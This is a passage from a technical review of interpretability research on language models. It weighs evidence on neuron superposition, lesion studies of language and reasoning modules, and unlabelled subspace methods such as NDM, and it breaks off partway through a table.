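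For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative sides, called poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

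Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to things related to what it first detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude it combined two unrelated features.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't rule out superposition. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for legal text and strongly negative for recipes. Each sign corresponds to one kind of text, so both pass the audit, but the neuron stores two features in one dimension. The toy model did the same when it stored features as pairs of opposite vectors. Such a neuron is still easy to interpret, because its sign shows which feature is present. The audit is therefore better evidence that neurons are interpretable than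 that each one stores only one feature.

Tigges and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They traced which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Activations on passages about very different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in each. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with much larger effects than the others, and the rest usually had only a few modes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

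These results mainly concern strong activations, which had most of the effect on later layers. Tigges and colleagues count an activation as strong if it is above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Weak activations are less specific. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on neurons' effects rather than on what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it can have a consistent effect even if unrelated prompts activate it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John".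 An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, uses the J-lens to interpret a neuron's vector. This tool, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The true share could be higher, because the J-lens may miss effects that don't correspond to anything the model could say, such as keeping track of a position in the text.

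Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be read from single neurons even though no one neuron stores it. This is a weak form of unit-level structure, since a module would also have to be separable from the rest of the model.

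In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected readable neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

### Superposition in the residual stream only

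Even if MLP neurons each had one job, other parts of the model could still use superposition. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that well-trained transformers near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because it has to carry the outputs of all earlier layers, while each MLP block handles only its own computation.

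Compressing features in both the stream and the neurons would also create too much interference. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream receives small unwanted contributions from other features. If it represents only one feature, its nonlinearity can filter out many of these contributions before it writes anything. If it represents several, noise from both the stream and its own mixture of features enters the next computation. Linsefors thinks the work of correcting these errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra features.

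Another part of the argument is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. With enough neurons for every component, the model would not need superposition. This depends on VPD finding all the components, because missing or merging some would also produce a low count.

The claim about the residual stream is fairly well supported, because token directions in real models overlap about as much as superposition predicts. The evidence about MLP neurons is more indirect. Neither a mixed neuron nor a neuron with one main function is enough to establish whether there is superposition. Even if every neuron has one main function, a further feature could be spread thinly over hundreds of them. An audit of single neurons would miss that feature, particularly if it ignored weak activations.

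### Measurements and judgements

The figures for loss are measurements, so anyone who removes the same activations on the same text should get nearly the same result. Saying that a neuron has "one main job" takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one thing or two. Cammarata says the share of such neurons changes with that decision and with how far down a neuron's weaker activations one looks. The Fellows' figure of about 1% similarly depends on what counts as unrelated. The number of modes depends on both measurement and judgement, because the circuits come from the model but researchers have to choose how similar two of them must be to be grouped together.

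A stricter way to check descriptions is to use them to make predictions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model then had to predict, from the description alone, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is meaningful but easy, because a random passage rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so even the vague description "American places" might do well for a Colorado neuron.

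In their second, harder test, they removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the second model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a rater's impression, although they don't show how well the descriptions cover a neuron's weak activations.

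Controls matter here because people and models can find meaning in almost anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a well-known brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They point out that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A figure such as 90% therefore means little without the score the same rater would give to random directions or an untrained model. Tigges and colleagues did include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of circuits.

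The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results come from, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training. Descriptions that work only on ordinary text would be least reliable on unusual inputs like these, where unexpected behaviour is most likely. Szatkowski and colleagues found large differences between tests, which is another reason not to assume that one collection of text is enough.

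Several researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood.

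These reactions came before the technical paper and the replies to it, so they don't address the later measurements. Hilton's figure is also a judgement. It doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

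## Switching off the neurons for language and for reasoning

To find out whether a model's skills depend on separate neurons, researchers have to identify the neurons that one skill depends on, switch them off, and see what else fails. Even a complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't show this.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this with T5 in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, whose title refers to modules that form without anyone designing them. They collected 576 yes-or-no distinctions of three kinds: 529 between two senses of a word, 39 between true and false facts, and 8 between the labels in standard language tasks. For each neuron, they measured how well its activation alone predicted the answer. The best 1% of neurons for one distinction overlapped more with the best neurons for other distinctions of the same kind than with those for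 distinctions of another kind.

They then sorted the neurons in each MLP block into 16 groups of related neurons. For the language tasks, 12% of the groups contained significantly more specialised neurons than chance would predict, compared with 0.7% when they assigned neurons to groups at random. The groups' specialisations settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons settled after about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model first learns a rough division of labour and then refines it.

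Adding noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for their role in the language tasks, reduced accuracy on such tasks to roughly the level of guessing. But the damaged model was tested only on tasks of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage spared word senses or facts.

A follow-up also raises doubts about what the groups represent. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) found one group of neurons that was very active on two of eight tasks and barely active on two others. Each pair had one task about paraphrases and one about whether a sentence follows from another, so the group's activity seemed to depend more on the data set than on the skill. Another group was active on all eight tasks.

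### Finding the neurons for a task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of skills from neuroscience. In the human brain, largely separate networks handle language, formal problems such as maths and code, reasoning about physical events, and reasoning about other people's minds. The researchers assembled 46 tasks: 8 for language, 20 for formal reasoning, 9 for physical reasoning and 9 for social reasoning. Many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment to networks is partly a hypothesis. The researchers tested six open models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

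Each task consists of minimal pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A formal pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In a social pair, Ali has just won a competition in one prompt and lost it in the other, and the question is how Ali feels. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly. They dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 25%.

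The direct way to find the neurons behind "are" would be activation patching: give one neuron at a time its value from the "key" prompt and see how far the model's preference shifts towards "is". These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so this would take millions of runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the shifts together. It needs one run on each prompt to record the neurons' values, and one backward pass to calculate how steeply the preference for "are" over "is" changes with each neuron. A neuron's score is

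(value on "keys" − value on "key") × slope.

Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and raising it by 1 would increase the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is then 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron scores zero if it has the same value on both prompts, or if its slope is zero because it has no influence on the verb.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two values, which a nonlinear network doesn't guarantee. Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token of the prompt, added them up over all pairs in a task, and selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

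This procedure leaves out neurons that the model uses in the same way for both prompts. A neuron that helps the model recognise "table" as a noun could be essential for processing the sentence and still score zero. The top 0.1% for a task are therefore only the neurons that carry the difference between the task's two answers, not all the neurons the model needs for the task.

### How many neurons the tasks share

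The neuron sets for two tasks had an average overlap of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. These figures use the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In a model with two million neurons, each task has a set of 2,000, so two tasks share about 460 neurons at 12.9% overlap and about 120 at 3.0%.

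Two random sets of this size would share about two neurons. If each set contains a fraction f of all neurons, the expected Jaccard index is about f/(2 − f), which is 0.05% for f = 0.001. So tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. Part of this excess arises because most of the important neurons lie in the middle and later layers. But even if both sets were drawn at random from the same tenth of the network, the expected overlap would be only 0.5%.

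Tasks from different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so these neurons form partial modules at most.

When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the clusters still largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models. Arithmetic, for example, shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning.

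The contrast depends heavily on how many neurons count as important. The table gives the overlaps for all six models, next to the accuracy that one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, lost when the researchers disrupted the same share of its neurons:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
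|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains is statistically significant at every threshold, so it isn't an artefact of choosing 0.1%. But with 5% of the neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. The neurons that matter most for a task are quite specific to its domain, but those further down the ranking are less so, and there is no natural boundary between modules.

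### What each lesion costs

To check that the selected neurons matter, Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, they ran a language task with the prompt "Some customers know these", which should continue with "men", and set the top neurons for a different task, subject–verb agreement, to the values they have when the prompt ends in "this", which calls for "man". If the two tasks use the same neurons, the model should now tend to choose "man".

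Within a domain, this cost an average of 25.9 percentage points of accuracy. Across domains it cost 2.5. The size of the effect varied a lot between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons disrupted, own tasks | Own neurons disrupted, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons disrupted, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
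| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall figure of 25.9 mainly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the figure to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between lesions within and across domains was not statistically significant in either direction.

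Language and formal reasoning come close to the double dissociation that neuropsychologists look for. Performance on each domain's tasks falls far more when that domain's neurons are switched off than when another domain's are. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this, because all the lesions in a model are the same size and the models' average accuracy before the damage was between 81% and 85% in every domain. However, the researchers did not match the tasks for how often similar text occurs in training.

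They also give a single illustrative example from free writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. With the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatically but wrongly concluded that the heat-aged band would return closer to its original length.

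### Shared words and shared contrasts

Tasks from one domain also have similar prompts. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so a model might use the same neurons for tasks in the same domain because of their wording rather than the reasoning they require.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They tried four measures of similarity. The best used a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences, and its clusters matched the four domains with a score of only 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity could explain. But this remaining effect of domain was much smaller with the sentence model (a standardised coefficient of 0.14) than with the three cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning may therefore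 explain a good part of the neuron overlap, and a better measure of meaning might explain more. A stricter control would measure prompt similarity in the tested models' own middle layers, where words have already combined into sentence meanings.

As another control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). It did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both prompts of a reasoning pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues argue that vocabulary alone doesn't produce the four domains, since GPT-2 presumably represents the difference between words for feelings and words for materials. The result is reasonable evidence that the pattern depends on being able to do the tasks, but it is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation,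 because a much larger model also represents meaning in more detail.

Neither control addresses whether tasks share neurons because they depend on the same contrast. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural. Neurons that represent grammatical number would be important for all five, and disrupting them would damage performance on all five, even if the model had no general module for language. Several social tasks similarly depend on whether something good or bad happened. The toy experiments on superposition suggested that a network would more readily have one subspace per variable than one per skill, and the results here may partly reflect the same tendency. The overlap between arithmetic and code is harder to explain this way, because the answers to the code tasks include words such as "apple" and "win" as well as numbers.

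### Earlier searches for a language network

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for brain-like specialisation in language models with a test that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. These units were coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons.

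Setting the top 1% of these units to zero ruined the language abilities of all ten models tested. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units set to zero, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog." Setting even 0.125% of the units to zero clearly lowered scores on standard language tests.

The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding problems by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the first set had the expected effect on maths problems in three of ten models, and removing the second had the expected effect on questions about beliefs in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and the study used only one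 benchmark for each kind of reasoning, so the more consistent results of Han and colleagues could come from larger models, a better method or both.

The two studies disagree about how damage to language affects reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at every task posed in words. Han and colleagues found almost no effect on other domains, even when they set their language neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B. Much of this disagreement comes from how each study selected its units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with made-up words, which picks out whatever the model uses to process sentences at all. Han and colleagues found a much narrower set by comparing "keys" with "key", which picks out the neurons that choose the right form of a word.

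Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the units identified in the earlier work aren't a language network. A few units in each layer can have values 20 times as large as the others. A method that looks for large differences in activation tends to select these outliers, and setting them to zero does enormous damage whatever their function. Random units are a poor control because they include few outliers. However, the selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code, while random units did not, which supports the original interpretation.

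Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, here meaning sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five "formal" tasks, such as agreement and plurals, with five "functional" ones, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they ranked the connections with a refined form of attribution patching and kept just enough of them to recover 85% of the model's performance, while every other connection carried values from the alternative prompt.

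The median overlap between the circuits for two formal tasks was 0.15, only slightly more than the 0.11 between those for a formal and a functional task, so the circuits did not form a language network. The circuits for arithmetic in symbols and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal ones about as much, so the functional circuits did not overlap with the formal ones just because the questions were in words.

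A second measure separated the two groups of tasks more clearly. Hanna and colleagues ran each task with only another task's circuit intact and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The median was 11% between two formal tasks and 14% between two functional ones, but only 1% or 5% between the groups, depending on which group's circuit was kept. Even the percentages within a group are small, but a circuit that lacks one essential link may fail completely, so the measure can understate how much two tasks have in common.

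Every circuit also contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". This is consistent with the separate neurons in the larger models, because these circuits count a whole block as one component, so two tasks share a block even if they use entirely different neurons in it. The top 0.1% of neurons is also a much smaller part of the model than a working circuit. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, they needed about a quarter of the model.

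### Neurons that every task needs

Methods based on minimal pairs tend to miss components shared across tasks, which Ji, Chen and colleagues looked for in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026). They gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, maths, coding and multilingual questions, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then set more and more of these neurons to zero, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed. They counted single channels in both the attention heads and the MLP blocks as neurons.

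In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 of these "keystone" neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced the model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks. Removing 90 random neurons lowered its general-knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Repeating the search with different prompts found mostly the same neurons, with an average overlap between 74% and 97% depending on the model.

The models probably scored zero because they no longer produced usable answers, not because they lost each skill separately. The general-knowledge benchmark is multiple choice, so a model that had merely forgotten everything would still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 keystone neurons also reduced all four scores to zero, but it made the model only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text.

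Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on its keystone neurons having the right value for each token, not just a large constant value. When Ji and colleagues replaced these neurons' values with averages instead of zeros, the model still collapsed.

A model can have such neurons and still have modules elsewhere, just as the chip that Jonas and Kording studied had some transistors that every game needed and others that only one game needed. The values of keystone neurons vary little relative to their size, so many of these neurons probably have similar values on both prompts of a minimal pair and get low attribution scores. Han and colleagues' report that domains are nearly independent therefore applies to the neurons that distinguish answers, and all the domains may still need a shared set of other neurons.

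### When other parts compensate

A lesion may also do little damage because other neurons carry the same information, or because later layers react to their changed input and partly restore the answer.

There are signs of such robustness in Qwen2.5-32B. In the main experiments, Han and colleagues gave the selected neurons values from the alternative prompt, which actively point to the wrong answer. When they used average values instead, which only remove information, the damage within domains was much smaller:

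| Domain | Values from the alternative prompt | Average values |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points |

Lesions within a domain still did more harm than lesions across domains. But the model lost less than two points without the information in its most important neurons for a similar physical task. It must have had other ways to reach most of its answers, such as using the many neurons outside the top 0.1%.

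Han and colleagues did not test whether compensation also hides damage across domains. Suppose physical reasoning normally uses some of the language neurons, but later layers can make up for their loss. The lesion would then appear to spare physical reasoning, and the two domains would look more separate than they are. Attribution scores don't avoid this problem, because the slope includes the response of later layers to a small change. One could measure the direct effect of a lesion by holding the later components at their normal values. The circuit experiments of Hanna and colleagues also limit compensation, because everything outside the circuit carries values from the wrong prompt and can't restore the right answer.

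### Modules without an energy budget

The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when fewer neurons are active at a time. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep most neurons inactive, so some neuroscientists have suggested that the brain has specialised networks because they save energy. Studying brains alone can't settle this, because every brain has both limited energy and difficult tasks to perform, and either could lead to specialisation.

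Han and colleagues argue that metabolic cost is not *necessary* for specialisation, because language models develop specialised neurons for roughly the same domains as the brain even though their training loss doesn't penalise active neurons. This follows if one accepts that the models' partial modules are the same kind of specialisation as the brain's. Energy could still have been an important cause of specialisation in the brain.

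The models' training does create some pressure of this kind, though. Li and colleagues found that neurons drift towards inactivity early in training, even on random data, and this drift could have some of the same effects as a need to save energy.

Some of the resemblance between brains and language models could come from the text the models learn from, and not from a general principle of intelligent systems. People wrote that text, and their division between physical and social matters may shape which words and ideas occur together in it. This weakens Han and colleagues' comparison of the shared organisation to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately.

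They propose interference as an alternative explanation to energy. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, an understanding of motives and enough physics to judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of these, the signals could corrupt each other. During training, an update that improved the model's grammar might also damage its grasp of physics.

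None of the experiments tests this explanation, but one result fits it. A model needs grammar alongside almost every other skill, so separate neurons should help language most, and language does have by far the smallest overlap with the other domains. Formal and social reasoning should be less separate, to the extent that topics like Python code and people's feelings rarely appear in the same passage. One could test whether interference is the cause by training otherwise identical models on text in which two skills always or never occur together.

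## Searching for subspaces and modules without labels

Researchers who look for a language module and a reasoning module have already chosen how to divide the model. If two sets of prompts differ, even if only in wording, somewhat different neurons will respond to them, and the search will return two partly separate sets of neurons. It can't reveal that the model is divided along other lines. An unlabelled search uses only the activations, and researchers work out what the resulting parts mean afterwards. If the parts then match something recognisable, the match is harder to dismiss because the researchers didn't specify it in advance.

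Methods that search without labels always return something. A clustering algorithm set to produce ten groups will produce ten, even from random noise. Evidence that a search has found real structure therefore has to come from results that the method didn't guarantee in advance.

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), a project from a training programme for alignment researchers, looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The ideal demonstration would be to remove everything except the part responsible for code and have the model continue a passage of Shakespeare with code.

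The project did not get close to identifying modules without labels. One existing approach scores how strongly a network's connections cluster, but attention layers are hard to represent as a graph. Another looks for bottlenecks where a module might output a short summary of its work, but the residual stream carries information around every block. The project instead compared activations on ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, particularly near the end, activations from the papers resembled each other, as did those from some of the code. Activations from the news articles showed little similarity. The project found no strong evidence for or against modules.

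This comparison could hardly have settled the question, because similar activations show only that two texts have something in common, which would also be true in a model with no modules. The project also plotted single coordinates of the residual stream, and one of them clearly separated the texts in the larger model. But those coordinates have no special status, and the write-up suggests trying other directions, though it is hard to know which ones.

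### Learning where to cut

Huang and Hahn designed neighbor distance minimization (NDM) to find the directions from activations alone. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Cut the new coordinates into blocks of equal size.
3. Within each block, find each activation's nearest neighbor in a large sample, and adjust R to shorten the average distance.
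4. At intervals, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, relative to their size. Merge pairs above a threshold, and continue until none remain.

A small example shows why short distances are useful. Suppose a layer stores two independent variables, a and b, each along its own axis, and each takes one of ten irregularly spaced values. In a sample of 50 tokens, a given token has a 99% chance of sharing its value of a with another token, so its nearest neighbor on that axis is usually at distance zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate a mix of a and b. Two tokens then coincide on an axis only if they match in both variables, and a given token has only a 39% chance of having such a match in the sample. Shortening the nearest-neighbor distances therefore turns the axes back towards a and b.

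This also makes the blocks more independent. A standard measure of dependence among S blocks is their total correlation,

C = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(whole),

where H is entropy, the average amount of information in a value. If all values are equally likely, a and b contain 3.3 bits each and 6.6 bits together, so C is zero along the original axes. After the 45-degree turn, either coordinate alone identifies both variables. Each then contains 6.6 bits, and C rises to 6.6. The entropy of the whole is the same after any rotation, so a rotation that lowers the total entropy of the blocks must lower C. Points with close neighbors have low entropy, and a common way to estimate entropy uses the logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbor. NDM minimises the distance itself, because taking the logarithm didn't help in practice, so it reduces total correlation only approximately.

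Independent blocks can still be meaningless, because any Gaussian cloud of points, even pure noise, splits into independent blocks along its principal directions. NDM recovered the groups in the grouped-feature toy model, almost perfectly in the smaller cases, but a language model has no known groups to check the results against.

### Testing the blocks on known circuits

Circuits that researchers have already traced are the closest thing to known correct answers. Huang and Hahn used two in GPT-2 Small. One completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", by detecting the repeated name and avoiding it. The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn ran five tests, each at a point where a circuit has finished writing a piece of information that later layers haven't yet used. They replaced one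 block at a time with its value from a prompt where that information differed, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

If a single block contains the information, that block should have nearly all the effect. Huang and Hahn measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when all S blocks have the same effect and (S − 1)/S when one block has all of it. After looking at some raw results, they set 0.6 as the threshold for a good score. One huge block among many tiny ones would also score well, so they repeated the calculation with each effect divided by the block's number of dimensions, and separately with each effect divided by the block's variance.

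| Information changed | Layer | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Position of the repeated name, read at its second mention | 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Position of the repeated name, read at the end of the prompt | 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

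NDM's subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks built from clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for a random rotation. Blocks along the principal directions averaged 0.38 or 0.32, depending on their order, so NDM found more than the independence that any Gaussian cloud would have along its principal directions.

The previous-token scores are close to 0.91, the maximum for the 11 blocks at that layer. For the starting year, one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, the next block by 5, and no other by more than 2. The results are less consistent at layer 8, where the name's position falls below the threshold on the effect per variance, and the name itself falls below it on the raw effect and the effect per dimension. On the raw effect, the SAE clusters scored 0.73 and 0.74 in the two layer-8 tests, better than NDM in both.

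The score of 0.71 is also the best from 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests. The 24 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and averaged 0.63. Since 22 of them beat the best SAE clusters, picking the best setting doesn't explain NDM's advantage, but it probably makes 0.71 optimistic. The scores also depended on the text used. These activations came from MiniPile, a varied collection of documents. Six settings that had scored between 0.58 and 0.71 scored between 0.54 and 0.61 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data. More varied text may make the blocks easier to find, but the result shows that the blocks depend on the sample as well as the model.

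To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million stored activations for ones that pointed in nearly the same direction within that block, then looked for what the texts that produced them had in common. At layer 4, separate blocks represented the previous token, the position in the text, the topic, and whether a word had occurred before. Five other blocks, which took up 512 of the 768 dimensions, represented the last few tokens in slightly different ways. Two blocks had no clear meaning at layer 4, and four of 13 had none at layer 9.

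These blocks hold variables rather than skills, as the mutual-exclusion account of superposition predicts. But NDM selects for independence, and a variable such as position in the text is nearly independent of the topic, while a skill such as arithmetic is closely tied to it. NDM would therefore favour variables over skills however the model was organised.

### Remembered facts and stated facts

Huang and Hahn also tried NDM on two larger models, with prompts that contradict what the models have learned. For example, a prompt states that "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and later ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". They replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name to prevent recall, and only the first mention to prevent copying, since the final sentence then no longer matched the earlier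 one. They then patched one block at a time, in a single layer, with values from these altered prompts.

Qwen2.5-1.5B originally gave the copied answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the values in one 256-dimension block with those from the prompt without recall raised this to 100%. Replacing them with those from the prompt without copying did not change the share of recalled answers. This block was important for recall but not for copying, while another block, of 64 dimensions, was important for copying but not for recall. The two subspaces therefore show a double dissociation. NDM found them without labels for recall or copying, although Huang and Hahn chose the best of several settings.

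Blocks of Qwen's ordinary, unrotated coordinates were already fairly independent of each other, but patching them tended to affect copying and recall together, so independence isn't enough to separate the two.

The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is weaker. Some blocks strongly affected one route and barely affected the other, but Huang and Hahn examined the contents of the important blocks only in Qwen. The best merging threshold for Gemma was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

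Nobody has traced either route in detail, so the blocks may not contain the facts themselves. For instance, a block could matter for copying because it signals that a name has occurred before. Patching can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, though Huang and Hahn argue that this is less likely when the blocks are nearly independent.

NDM's design also limits what it can find. Its blocks start with 32 dimensions in GPT-2, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma, and can only grow. A variable with a few possible values, such as sentiment, therefore can't have a small block to itself, and a two-dimensional circle for the days of the week would share its block with at least 30 other dimensions. The number of blocks also depends on the settings, and ranged from 5 to 19 per layer in GPT-2.

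NDM also requires its blocks to be orthogonal to each other, so its results can't be evidence that a model's subspaces are orthogonal. The planes that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found for the language and topic timers weren't orthogonal, so NDM would have to merge them or assign their shared direction to only one of them.

### Features that fire together

Another approach is to group units that are active at the same time. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this across the layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, such as one ending "The capital city of China is", they took the five strongest SAE features at every token and layer. They linked two features in neighboring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general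 text. The remaining features formed separate connected groups, and usually only two or three of these had much effect on the answer. The main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency.

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers to questions with new wording. When they switched off the features for China and amplified those for Nigeria, a question about China's language got the answer "English". They could also change the relation, for example from language to capital, or both at once:

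| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
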